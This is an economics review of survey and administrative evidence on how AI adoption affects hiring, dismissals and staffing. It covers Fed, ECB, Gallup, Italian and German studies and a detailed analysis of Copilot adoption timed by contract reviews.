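Part of the contrast may come from how the effects were estimated. The estimate for managers relies only on random assignment, while the estimate for tax advisers also reflects their beliefs before the experiment. Advisers who already thought that machines could do much of the work were probably more favorable toward AI. A simple comparison of informed and uninformed advisers might therefore show a smaller rise in planned adoption, or none.

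## What employers say AI has done and will do to their staffing

In several surveys about how AI has changed their workforce and what they expect it to do next, most employers say it has had no effect so far. Those that report an effect mention reduced hiring far more often than dismissals, and nearly as many have hired extra people because of AI as have reduced hiring.

### Reported effects so far

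*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, broadly defined to include robots and machine learning for data processing, but only 41% used language models to generate text.

The executives chose one of five answers about how AI had affected their number of employees over the past three years, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. More than 90% reported no effect. To calculate averages, the researchers counted changes of more than 5% as 7.5% and smaller changes as 2.5%. The average reported effect was −0.14% in Britain, −0.09% in the United States, +0.07% in Germany and +0.32% in Australia.

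The US Census Bureau, which has a much larger sample, has asked businesses twice how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 2.8% of firms saw an increase and 2.6% a decrease in the winter of 2023–24. Two years later, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%. These are almost certainly shares of the firms that use AI, because the 5.4% reporting a change in the first winter is more than the roughly 5% of all firms that used AI then. In the second winter, 18% of firms used AI, so the 2.0% reporting a decrease would be about 0.4% of all American firms.

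Neither survey shows whether firms that shrank dismissed people or hired fewer. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks about dismissals and reduced hiring separately in an August survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey. The table combines results from the New York Fed's *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). All answers cover the six months before each survey.

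| Service firms | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI (share of all service firms) | 25% | 40% | 61% |
| Dismissed staff because of AI (share of AI users) | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Hired fewer people because of AI (share of AI users) | Not asked | 12% | About 15% |
| Hired more people because of AI (share of AI users) | 5% | 11% | About 13% |
| Retrained staff because of AI (share of AI users) | 24% | Just over a third | Just over a third |

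The number of firms using AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, so the same percentage of users represents many more firms in 2026. The share of all service firms that dismissed staff because of AI fell from 2.5% to 0.4% and then rose to 2.4%, with no clear trend. The share that hired fewer people because of AI rose from about 5% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the share that hired more rose from 4% to 8%, with some firms doing both.

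The high figure for dismissals in 2024 may be due to chance. The New York Fed does not give the number of respondents, but if 200 service firms had answered, 50 would have used AI and only five would have dismissed anyone because of it. No manufacturer reported such dismissals in any of the three years, though half used AI by 2026. A few had hired fewer people, and more than 20% of the AI users had retrained staff.

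### How much firms and executives use AI

Most firms that use AI still use it lightly. Among firms using AI in the New York Fed's 2026 survey, the median service firm had 17% of its workers using it, and the median manufacturer had 7%. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of American firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800.

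Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives how much they used AI themselves in a typical week. About 28% did not use it, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. The average was 1.5 hours, or about two hours among those who used it. The average for British executives had risen from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year. American employees averaged 1.8 hours.

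These hours may explain why staffing has changed so little. If an employee uses AI for 1.8 hours a week and does twice as much work in that time, the firm gains 1.8 hours, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. In a firm of nine people, the total gain is less than half of one full-time job, spread over nine different jobs. But hours of personal use will become a poor measure as firms hand more work to AI agents, which can run unattended for hours.

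*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that firms were more likely to have cut employment because of AI if they used it in more business functions or had invested more in their operations to use it. After accounting for both, there was no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for individual tasks. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a firm has to reorganise its work before it needs fewer people. Tabarrok reports, however, that 64% of adopters changed nothing about their business to use AI.

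### What employers expect

Executives expect larger effects in the future. In the four-country survey, 63% expected AI to have no effect on employment at their firms over the next three years, 26% expected a cut and about 11% an increase. On average, they expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4%. British executives expected the largest cut, 1.4%, up from 0.8% in early 2025. American executives expected a cut of 1.2%.

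The average depends heavily on a few firms. The 8% of executives who expected a cut of more than 5% account for over half of the expected losses. The researchers counted each of them as expecting a 7.5% cut. If these executives had expected 15%, the average would be −1.3% instead of −0.7%.

Yotzov and colleagues convert the 0.7% into about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. Their data imply a larger number, because the four-country average weights each country by how many firms responded, and only about 1,000 of the nearly 6,000 were American. The United States has about 135 million private-sector employees, so a 1.2% cut there would be 1.6 million jobs before counting the other three countries.

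The researchers revised the paper in October 2026. According to Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter about AI and work, 78% of firms in the new version use AI, and AI's net effect on employment so far is still close to zero. More than 40% of firms now expect AI to raise or lower their employment, compared with 37% in the earlier version. The researchers had planned to add central banks from other countries, so some of these changes may come from a different mix of firms.

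*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 financial executives of American companies in late 2025. Weighted to represent the whole economy, their answers implied that AI would reduce employment by just under 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs, with a 95% confidence interval from 262,000 to 741,000. Finance and high-skill services accounted for about three-quarters of the expected losses. Three years at that rate would nearly match the 1.2% reduction that American executives expected in the four-country survey.

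The Atlanta Fed's forecast is harder to interpret because the survey question was ambiguous. In March 2026, Barrero and colleagues asked American executives how AI would affect their "hiring levels" over the next 12 months. The average answer was −0.8% for workers with college degrees and −1.1% for those without. If respondents took "hiring levels" to mean the number of people they hire, a 1% drop would be roughly 600,000 fewer hires a year, since American employers made 63 million hires in 2025. If they took it to mean their total staff, the drop would be over 1.3 million jobs. The first reading fits the survey of financial executives much better.

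These forecasts also leave out part of AI's effect on employment. Barrero and colleagues point out that existing firms can't report the jobs that new firms will create, and that executives don't predict how much higher productivity and incomes across the economy will increase demand.

Employees are more optimistic than executives. When Yotzov and colleagues asked about 3,000 people in the United States the same questions, employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years. Employees may know less about their employer's plans, and they may be slow to notice a cut that comes mainly from reduced hiring, because nobody they work with loses a job.

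### Which workers employers expect to hire

New York firms that had hired fewer people by August 2025 had mostly cut back on jobs that require a college degree. The Atlanta Fed's respondents, by contrast, expected workers without degrees to lose slightly more than workers with degrees. The results are not directly comparable, because the New York Fed counted firms that had already reduced hiring, while Barrero and colleagues averaged the size of the changes that the Atlanta Fed's respondents expected.

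Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked about experience instead of education. In the summer of 2026, they surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes tax consultants. The managers predicted how the availability of AI would affect their hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
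|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Managers expected to hire fewer juniors and, to a lesser extent, fewer experienced people, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to supervise AI. Firms with at least 100 employees were the most likely to expect a drop. In the information economy, 43% of these firms expected to hire fewer juniors.

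The researchers also ran an experiment in which they described a lasting need for extra capacity and asked managers how likely their firm would be to use AI instead of hiring another junior. Managers who read that the work was complex and required judgement rated this likelihood 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale than those who read that it was standardised. Managers who personally used AI at least several times a week rated it 0.39 points higher than others, after accounting for firm size, industry and how many kinds of AI the firm used. This difference was not part of the experiment and is only a correlation, as is the similar finding that regular AI users among the German tax advisers planned to hire less. Rost and Stephany did not ask about dismissals.

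When firms need different kinds of staff, they can hire and dismiss more people without changing their total employment. A firm that dismisses two clerks and hires two data analysts would truthfully report that AI had not changed its number of employees. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed financial executives, who expected the share of staff in routine clerical work to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028 and the share in skilled technical work to rise.

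### How forecasts compare with outcomes

The New York Fed also asks firms what they expect to do because of AI over the next six months. In August 2024, 12% of service firms that planned to use AI expected to dismiss staff because of it. A year later, 1% of AI users had done so. In August 2025, 13% expected dismissals, and 4% reported them a year later.

The forecast percentages are based on firms that planned to use AI, and the outcome percentages on a larger group that had used it. The table converts both to approximate shares of all service firms by multiplying each percentage by its group's share of those firms.

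| Response to AI | Expected in 2024 | Reported in 2025 | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing staff | 3.8% | 0.4% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| Hiring fewer people | Not asked | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Hiring more people | 6% | 4% | 4% to 7% | 8% |
| Retraining staff | 17% | 14% | 21% | 21% |

On this basis, the 2025 forecasts were fairly accurate for hiring and retraining, but firms predicted more than twice as many dismissals as they later reported. Adjustment costs may be the reason, because a firm has to pay to dismiss someone but not to leave a vacated post empty.

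The forecasts and the later reports cover different periods. A forecast made in August covers the months up to about February, and the next survey asks about the six months after that. Firms could therefore have made their planned dismissals in the autumn and had none to report the following August. But timing could explain the whole gap only if dismissals were concentrated in the autumn and winter of both years.

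Yotzov and colleagues defend their executives' predictions by showing that past forecasts of sales and employment were closely related to what happened a year later. In one of the two national panels they tested, firms that predicted one percentage point more employment growth than others grew about 0.47 points more, so the forecasts were informative but tended to exaggerate differences between firms. Researchers can check forecasts of total employment against actual employment, but they can't check forecasts of AI's effect in the same way, because nobody observes how many people a firm would have employed without AI.

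### What executives have to guess

The same problem affects reports about the past. If a firm had 50 employees three years ago and has 50 today, but would have grown to 53 without AI, then AI reduced its employment by about 6%. An executive who compares today's staff list with the old one will report that nothing changed.

The wording of a question can make employers more or less likely to overlook hires that never happened. The New York Fed asked whether firms had hired fewer workers than they would have without AI, and about 15% of AI-using service firms said yes. The Census Bureau asked only how AI had affected total employment, and 2.0% reported a decrease. The samples differ in region and industry, and a firm that hires fewer people for one job may hire more for another. Still, many of the Census Bureau's respondents may have overlooked hires they would have made without AI.

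Executives can also attribute too much to AI. In the German survey by Rost and Stephany, 41.9% of firms with falling revenue that expected a further fall predicted that AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for firm size and industry. Struggling firms may have a stronger reason to save money with AI, but some managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would make anyway. Firms with sustained growth were more likely than the middle group to expect an increase in hiring, and also more likely to expect a decrease.

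British wholesalers and retailers expected AI to cut their employment by 2%, and hotels and restaurants by 1.8%, the largest cuts of any sector. Yet AI use was highest in finance and professional services, and hotels and restaurants expected much smaller productivity gains from AI than information firms did. Shops and restaurants had also faced increases in employers' payroll taxes and the minimum wage in April 2025, so their executives would find it difficult to say how much of a planned staff cut is due to AI.

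### Shares of firms and shares of jobs

A survey that counts every firm equally mostly describes small firms. TechInformed, a technology news site, cites Federal Reserve figures showing that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but 26.6% of employment. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and 56.2% of employment. If 99 firms each hire one extra person because of AI and one firm with 5,000 employees cuts 5% of its staff, 99% of the firms have grown, but total employment has fallen by 151 jobs.

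Weighting firms by employment matters most when large and small firms respond differently. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller firms expected a slight increase. However, Tabarrok found that weighting made almost no difference to the reported effects in the Census Bureau's data.

Weighting explains only part of the difference between surveys of AI use. It raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, still far below the 78% in Allen's note for the Federal Reserve (2026).

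Even a properly weighted share of firms does not measure the number of jobs gained or lost. Rost and Stephany warn that many firms could each cut hiring slightly while a few others increase it enough to make up for the loss. In the New York Fed's results, about 15% of AI-using service firms had hired fewer people and 13% had hired more, but we cannot tell which group had the larger effect without knowing how many fewer or more people each firm hired.

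### Why surveys could miss a fall in both hiring and dismissals

Few of these surveys distinguish between the ways in which a workforce can shrink or grow.

| Survey | Total staff | Hiring | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Yes | Follow-up for some British firms | Only as part of all departures |
| Census Bureau | Yes | No | No |
| New York Fed | No | More and fewer hires | More dismissals only |
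| Baslandze and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Barrero and colleagues | No | By education | No |
| Rost and Stephany | No | By experience | No |

In the British follow-up, Yotzov and colleagues asked firms that expected AI to reduce their employment how they would make the cut. The firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more departures. For a firm with 100 employees and the average British cut of 1.4%, that means roughly one fewer hire and half an extra departure over three years. This is close to what the theory of expected automation predicts, which is a clear fall in hiring and at most a small rise in dismissals. But departures can include resignations as well as dismissals, and the question went to only a sixth of the British sample. Since most of those firms did not expect a cut, the result probably rests on about 100 answers.

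None of the six surveys included a question about whether AI had led an employer to dismiss fewer people, so they could not detect the pattern that Brüll and colleagues reported for regular AI users. In Britain, only firms that expected to shrink received the follow-up question, so a firm that expected equal falls in hiring and dismissals would not have received it.

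## Hiring and dismissals at firms that use AI and firms that do not

Brüll and colleagues estimated how new information changed the plans of regular AI users, not whether firms with AI hire fewer people than firms without it. Most studies that compare the two find that AI users are at least as likely as non-users to be adding staff. But growing firms seem to choose to use AI more often, so users could hire more than non-users even if AI reduces hiring.

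### Euro area firms

The European Central Bank (ECB) regularly surveys firms about their business and finances, and in 2025 it twice added questions about AI. In June it asked whether firms had ever invested in AI. In December it asked how much they used AI: not at all, very infrequently or in pilot projects, moderately, or significantly. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as significant.

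*Artificial Intelligence* (Lebastard and Sondermann, 2026), an article on the ECB's blog, draws on a survey of about 5,000 firms. Two-thirds of them used AI, but only a quarter had invested in it. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues), a longer analysis of the same survey, reports that only 7% of firms were significant users.

The table shows how Lebastard and Sondermann's results vary by type of AI use. The results account for firm size, age, sector, country, investment, turnover, profit and business outlook.

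| Firms compared with others | Chance of adding staff |
|---|---|
| Use AI at all | No significant difference |
| Use AI significantly | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Have invested in AI | Nearly 2 points higher |
| Use AI for research and innovation | Higher |
| Use AI to reduce labour costs | Lower |
| Plan to invest in AI | Higher for the coming year |

Lebastard and Sondermann describe these results as being about hiring and firing, but the ECB asked firms only whether their total staff had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

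Their statistical model, an ordered probit, also assumes that using AI makes firms either more likely to grow or more likely to shrink, so it cannot show an increase in both. Suppose that 20% of non-users grew and 15% shrank. If the model estimates that users are 4 percentage points more likely to grow, it must also estimate that they are about 3 points less likely to shrink. Lebastard and Sondermann report less hiring and more layoffs at firms that use AI to save on labour, but both come from the same estimate and are therefore a single result.

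Those firms may also have decided to cut staff before they bought any AI. Lebastard and Sondermann note that only 15% of AI users gave labour costs as a reason, too few to offset the growth elsewhere. The true share may be higher, because the published percentages are probably shares of all the reasons given, not of firms. The ECB let firms name two reasons, yet the percentages that Ferrando and colleagues publish for the five options add up to 99%. If every firm named two, about 30% of firms named labour costs.

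Small firms account for the extra growth among AI users and investors. At large firms, AI made no difference to employment. But almost 90% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, which leaves few large non-users to compare them with.

Firms that already used or had invested in AI did not have markedly different hiring plans for the next year from firms that had not. Ferrando and colleagues estimate that significant users expected their headcount to grow by 1.1 percentage points more than non-users did, but the estimate is imprecise. A year may also be too short to see an effect. Lebastard and Sondermann mention an ifo Institute survey in which many German companies expected AI to lead to some job cuts over five years.

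### How growing firms distort the comparison

Imagine 200 firms with 100 employees each. Half are growing and would each hire 20 people a year without AI. The other half are stable and would each hire 10. AI reduces hiring by two people at every firm that uses it, and 80 of the growing firms adopt it, but only 20 of the stable ones do.

| | Growing firms | Stable firms | Average hires per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
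| Use AI | 80 firms hire 18 each | 20 firms hire 8 each | 16 |
| Do not use AI | 20 firms hire 20 each | 80 firms hire 10 each | 12 |

Firms that use AI hire an average of four more people than firms that do not, even though AI has lowered hiring at every firm that uses it. Without AI, the users would have hired an average of 18 people each, six more than the non-users. Economists call this six-person difference selection, and here it hides AI's true effect, which is two fewer hires per firm. A researcher who knew which firms were growing could find this effect by comparing growing users only with growing non-users.

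Selection can hide extra dismissals in the same way. For example, growing firms might dismiss two people a year and stable firms five, with AI adding one dismissal at each firm that uses it. If 80% of users and 20% of non-users are growing, users dismiss 3.6 people on average and non-users 4.4. Selection can also exaggerate AI's effect on dismissals if struggling firms adopt it to save money.

Several findings suggest that growing firms adopt AI first. In a survey by the British Chambers of Commerce, 65% of firms that expected to grow used AI, compared with 45% of those that expected to contract. Early adopters of the AI assistant Copilot were hiring more than other firms before they had it.

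Ferrando and colleagues found that significant users of AI in the euro area were 21 percentage points more likely than non-users to have added staff, after accounting only for firm size, sector and location. Lebastard and Sondermann also accounted for how the business was doing and found a difference of about 4 points. The two analyses differ in other ways too, but most of the 21-point difference is probably because significant users' businesses were growing.

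The estimate of 4 points could still be too high or too low. If AI helped these firms win customers, some of their growth in turnover is an effect of AI, and an analysis that accounts for turnover leaves out the resulting hiring. If they would have grown anyway, some selection probably remains, because two firms can both report higher turnover when one has grown by 2% and the other by 40%.

### More expansion and more cuts in the United States

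In February 2026, the polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed American adults. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* compared the 41% of workers whose organisation had adopted AI with those whose organisation had not.

| Employer | Workers who say it is hiring and expanding | Workers who say it is letting people go and shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes, has adopted AI | 34% | 23% |
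| All sizes, has not adopted AI | 28% | 16% |
| 10,000 or more employees, has adopted AI | 30% | 33% |
| 10,000 or more employees, has not adopted AI | 36% | 23% |

Workers at employers that had adopted AI reported both expansion and cuts more often than workers at other employers. With so many respondents, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Brüll and colleagues found the opposite, with lower hiring and lower dismissals among regular AI users, although the two results concern different questions.

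Among employers of all sizes, the share expanding exceeded the share cutting by 11 percentage points at firms that use AI and by 12 points at firms that do not. A model like the ECB's, which measures a shift in one direction, would show almost no effect in these figures.

Gallup's figures don't show whether individual AI adopters are both hiring and cutting. Each worker chose one description of the employer, so the percentages would be the same if some adopters only hired and others only cut. An employer that hired 50 people and dismissed 50 might count as expanding, shrinking or unchanged, depending on which of its workers Gallup asked. *AI-Adopting Firms Are Hiring And Firing More* (2026), a short article on the South African news site The Common Sense, interprets Gallup's result as churn, with adopters expanding in some areas while they cut in others. That may be true of some employers.

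The published percentages also do not account for industry. Technology companies, for instance, may adopt AI early and also change their staffing more often than schools do. Some workers may also know about their employer's AI only because managers mentioned it when announcing a reorganisation. Employers that reorganise would then be more likely to count as adopters.

If AI does cause the difference, uncertainty is a poor explanation for it, because uncertain employers should both hire and dismiss fewer people. A better explanation is that employers have decided what staff they need. Some would need fewer people, and others would need more people or different ones.

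Among the largest employers, those with AI were more likely to be cutting staff and less likely to be expanding, as one would expect if AI were replacing workers. But very large employers that had not adopted AI by 2026 are probably unusual in other ways. Gallup also reports that adoption among organisations rose by another six points in the second quarter of 2026, so the same comparison a few months later would cover a different mix of employers.

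### Custom-built AI in small British firms

*AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) analysed the British Chambers of Commerce survey, which 672 firms answered in January and February 2026. Most were small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), with up to 250 employees. Of the firms that used AI, 298 had only generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 65 had tools built for their organisation, such as a camera system that checks products for faults.

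About a fifth of the bespoke users said AI had reduced their headcount over the previous 12 months, compared with about 3% of firms with only generic tools. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for size, sector, region, profit margin and expected growth. Bespoke users also had about three times the odds of having restructured job roles. The headcount difference fits the Census Bureau's finding that American firms were more likely to have cut jobs if they had built AI into more of their business.

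This result is based on small numbers, as only around 20 firms in the survey had reduced their headcount because of AI. The bespoke users who had done so reported a "slight" decrease, which the questionnaire defined as 1% to 10%. In a firm of 18 people, a typical size for AI users in this survey, that is one job. The survey does not show whether employers dismissed someone or left a vacated post empty.

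Bharier and colleagues acknowledge that firms already planning to reduce staff may have chosen bespoke AI as part of the plan. Accounting for expected growth only partly corrects for this, because a firm can expect higher sales and still intend to run its office with fewer people. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause.

The survey also shows how opposite changes can cancel out. Among AI users, 14% of firms that planned to invest in AI training expected AI to reduce their headcount over the next year, compared with 4% of firms without such plans. Firms with training plans were also somewhat more likely to expect an increase (7% against 4%), though that difference could be due to chance. Training had no significant effect when the researchers put decreases and increases into one model, similar to the ECB's, but it had a clear effect when they analyzed decreases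 separately. The ECB's finding of no difference between users and non-users could hide opposite changes in the same way.

In 12 firms, AI did at least as much of the work as people. None had cut staff because of AI, and five expected it to increase their headcount over the next year. Among firms where people did most of the work, only 3.6% expected this. But 11 of the 12 expected to grow, and they were smaller on average than other AI users. Bharier and colleagues suggest that these firms are building their operations around AI from the start. Such firms have few existing jobs to cut, and many would probably be hiring with or without AI.

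### Italian firms before and after adoption

Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, followed Italian firms with at least 50 employees over time, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change at adopters − change at non-adopters.

If employment grew by 5% at adopters and 4% at non-adopters, the estimated effect of AI would be 1%.

The researchers linked a Bank of Italy survey from the third quarter of 2024 to company accounts and social security records. About 11% of firms already used AI, and a third considered it unimportant for their business. The researchers compared these two groups, leaving out firms that planned to adopt AI later, and treated 2016 to 2022 as the period before adoption.

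Ropele and Tagliabracci found no detectable effect on total employment. They estimate a rise of 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to +1.8%. White-collar employment rose by 2.3% and blue-collar employment fell by about 7%, so a firm can lose blue-collar workers and gain white-collar workers without changing much in size. The records do not show whether firms dismissed the blue-collar workers or waited for them to leave.

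Robots may explain some of the fall in blue-collar jobs, since the survey question gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI. Generative AI would be a surprising cause because it mostly does office work.

The method assumes that employment at adopters and non-adopters would have followed the same trend without AI. Ropele and Tagliabracci tested this assumption by comparing the two groups' trends before 2023. They found similar trends in total employment and the number of white-collar workers, but the blue-collar share of the workforce was already changing differently in the two groups. The trends in the number of blue-collar workers passed the test only narrowly, so the finding that AI reduces blue-collar employment is less secure than the other two.

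The study also probably underestimates the effects of AI, because the Bank of Italy did not ask firms when they had adopted it. The researchers treated 2023 as the first year for all of them, so a firm that introduced AI in the spring of 2024 counts as a user before it had any. The employment records also end in 2023, and one year is little time for a firm to shrink through attrition.

Like the ECB analysis, the Italian one controls for sales, so its estimate would leave out any workers a firm hired because AI helped it sell more. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because the researchers calculated them with a method meant for long data series and had only eight years of data.

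About 70% of survey respondents expected AI to have no effect on their number of employees, and about 17% expected a reduction. After adopting AI, firms expected their own prices to rise by 0.4 percentage points less over the next year, relative to non-adopters, which could bring in extra work. Adopters' uncertainty about business conditions over the next three years did not detectably change. This doesn't support the idea that AI makes employers hesitate, although uncertainty had already followed different trends among adopters and non-adopters before adoption.

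### Predicting European adoption from American firms

A firm may adopt AI because it is about to expand, and a difference-in-differences estimate would then wrongly include the expansion in the effect of AI. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to solve this problem in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. Using data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, they took the adoption rate of similar American firms as an instrument for each European firm's own adoption. A French machine maker that plans to expand may buy AI for that reason, but its plans do not affect whether machine makers in Ohio buy it.

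On this basis, AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4% and did not reduce total employment in the short run, though total employment would also stay the same if hires and dismissals fell equally. Workers at adopting firms also earned higher wages. Productivity rose most in medium-sized and large firms, whereas in the ECB's analysis small firms had added staff, so the firms that become more productive and the firms that hire more may not be the same ones.

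The instrument removes the influence of a single firm's plans, but not of trends that affect similar firms on both continents. Suppose demand for software rises everywhere, and American software firms adopt AI while European ones hire more people to meet the demand. The instrument would then predict higher employment in Europe even if AI had no effect on it, and could hide a real reduction in hiring. Comparing firms only within the same industry would help, but it would leave less variation in American adoption rates for estimating AI's effect.

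Random assignment would deal with selection more reliably, and the ECB's December survey included an experiment that could help. Researchers told half of the firms how many of their competitors had invested in AI. Ferrando and colleagues report that these firms then planned to devote nearly two percentage points more of their investment to AI. The ECB could later compare staff numbers in the two halves without distortion from growing firms adopting AI first. But as with Cullen and colleagues' experiment on Italian firms, any effect on staffing would probably be too small to detect.

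## Recorded hiring and departures after firms adopt AI

Growing firms tend to adopt AI first, so the best evidence on its effects comes from firms whose adoption date depended on something other than growth. Raymond and Dillon studied large companies whose adoption date depended on when they reviewed their software contracts. They and three other research teams used records of who works at each firm instead of managers' plans or impressions. Three of the four teams found less hiring of junior or young workers, and none found a clear rise in departures.

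### How contract reviews affected adoption

Companies use GitHub, a platform owned by Microsoft, to store and check their software code. In January 2023, GitHub began selling businesses Copilot, an assistant that completes lines of code and answers questions about them. Raymond and Dillon followed 5,414 multinational firms that were already GitHub customers and together employ about 38% of US programmers. They linked GitHub's licence records to employment histories that the data company Revelio Labs compiles mainly from LinkedIn profiles.

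A programmer at a large company usually needs approval from legal, security and purchasing staff to install such a tool. These staff already meet when the company reviews its GitHub contract, so a review is the easiest time to buy Copilot. Existing contracts had set the date of each firm's next review before Copilot went on sale to businesses, so a firm with a review in February 2023 had an easy opportunity to buy it months before a similar firm with a review in November. That difference in timing should have been unrelated to how many programmers either firm wanted to hire.

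In each of the months before their review, about 4% of firms without Copilot adopted it, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. One year later, the review had made firms about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot.

### From the effect of a review to the effect of adoption

Four quarters after a review, firms hired about 7% fewer technical staff, meaning people who build, test, secure or support software. At the average firm, technical hires fell from about 55 a quarter to 51.

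Most firms did not adopt Copilot because of the review. Some would have bought it by then anyway, and others still had not bought it a year later. If the review affected hiring only by leading firms to adopt Copilot, the whole fall must come from the roughly one firm in five that adopted because of it. Raymond and Dillon therefore divide one effect by the other:

effect of adoption on hiring = effect of review on hiring ÷ effect of review on adoption

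= −0.073 ÷ 0.215 ≈ −0.340.

The hiring effect of −0.340 is a difference in natural logarithms. Since e^−0.340 is about 0.71, adoption reduces hiring by 29%, from 55 people a quarter to 39. Dividing the four lost hires by 0.215 gives a similar reduction of about 19 people a quarter, from 55 to 36.

The division also magnifies any error in the hiring estimate almost fivefold. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, or from 21 to 60 hires a quarter. The monthly data give a somewhat clearer estimate of the effect of the review itself. Technical hiring was 7.6% lower twelve months after the review, with an interval from about −14% to just below zero. Hiring therefore probably fell, but the size of the fall among adopters is very uncertain.

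### Departures, staff numbers and vacancies

Technical separations were 2.9% higher a year after the review, but this is indistinguishable from no change because the interval runs from about −5% to +12%. For the firms that adopted because of the review, the quarterly interval runs from −28% to +89%. Raymond and Dillon can therefore rule out a large rise in departures across all reviewed firms, but not among those adopters.

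The number of technical staff did not detectably change either. The estimated fall was 1.6%, about what one would expect from the lower hiring. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so hiring 7.6% fewer would leave it with 16 fewer people after a year, or 2% of its technical staff. Raymond and Dillon calculate that hiring would have to stay this low for about two years before they could detect the gap in their data.

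Open job postings for technical staff fell by 14%, although this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Firms did not take detectably longer to fill their vacancies, but this evidence is weaker because postings were already staying open longer as firms approached their review. These results suggest that firms wanted fewer recruits rather than that they struggled to find them.

### Why the fall was largest for junior programmers

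To find out which jobs were affected, Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate, from descriptions of jobs that began before Copilot's launch, how much of each job consisted of writing, testing or explaining code. The average was 47% for software engineers and 5% for design engineers, many of whom work on hardware.

Hiring fell among juniors in code-heavy roles. Firms that adopted Copilot because of the review hired an estimated 40% fewer junior software engineers, though the interval for that estimate just includes zero. Their hiring of experienced engineers did not detectably fall. Overall, hiring did not fall detectably more in code-heavy roles than in other technical roles, or more among junior staff than among experienced staff. The most secure result in the study, significant at the 1% level, is that the gap between junior and experienced hiring widens as a role involves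 more code.

Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical recruits went into code-heavy roles. Raymond and Dillon's estimates imply that adoption lowers this share to 52%.

Firms also became choosier when hiring experienced software engineers. Three to four quarters after a review, new hires at this level averaged 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher.

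Firms hire fewer novices after adopting AI, even though AI tools often raise novices' output the most in experiments. Raymond and Dillon suggest this is because junior programmers mostly do separate, well-defined coding tasks that are easy to automate. Experienced engineers combine coding with design and coordination, and may use Copilot to do work they once gave to juniors.

### Testing the design

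The calculation assumes that a contract review affects hiring only through Copilot, but firms also change other purchases at a review. Before Copilot existed, the share of firms that increased their ordinary GitHub licences rose from about 10% to 40% around a review, and the share that cut them rose from 4% to 14%. A firm reconsidering its licences may also be reconsidering how many programmers it needs.

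Several results make it less likely that the firms were cutting costs generally. Copilot was the only AI product that GitHub's own sales staff sold. After a review, hiring did not fall for accountants, whom almost all of the firms employ, or for technical roles that involve less coding.

Those results do not rule out an effect of expectations. A manager who sees Copilot demonstrated at a review may decide that the firm will soon need fewer junior programmers and stop hiring them without buying the product. In that case, 29% would overstate the effect of adoption. Even among firms that bought it, Raymond and Dillon cannot separate responses to actual time savings from responses to what managers expected.

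They also ran a placebo test by pretending that each review had taken place a year earlier, before businesses could buy Copilot. If reviews coincide with annual hiring cuts, hiring should fall after these false dates too. It did not fall significantly, but this is only limited reassurance because the test covers just two quarters after the false date, and the real fall came mostly in the third and fourth quarters. At two quarters, hiring was about 3% lower after the false review and 5% lower after the real one, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The timing of the real fall is better evidence against a budget cycle, because hiring fell gradually as more firms bought Copilot and not at the time of the review.

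Firms with early reviews were also larger, because GitHub's sales staff had originally pursued the biggest customers at the start of the year. This difference seems to affect the estimates little, since they barely changed when Raymond and Dillon allowed large and small firms, and different industries, to follow separate hiring trends.

The 29% figure applies to firms that bought Copilot when a review made it easy but would not otherwise have bought it by then. Keener firms may have bought it to expand, and may have cut hiring less. Across the whole study, the average firm was 47 years old and had more than 8,000 staff, which makes it very different from a German tax practice with nine employees.

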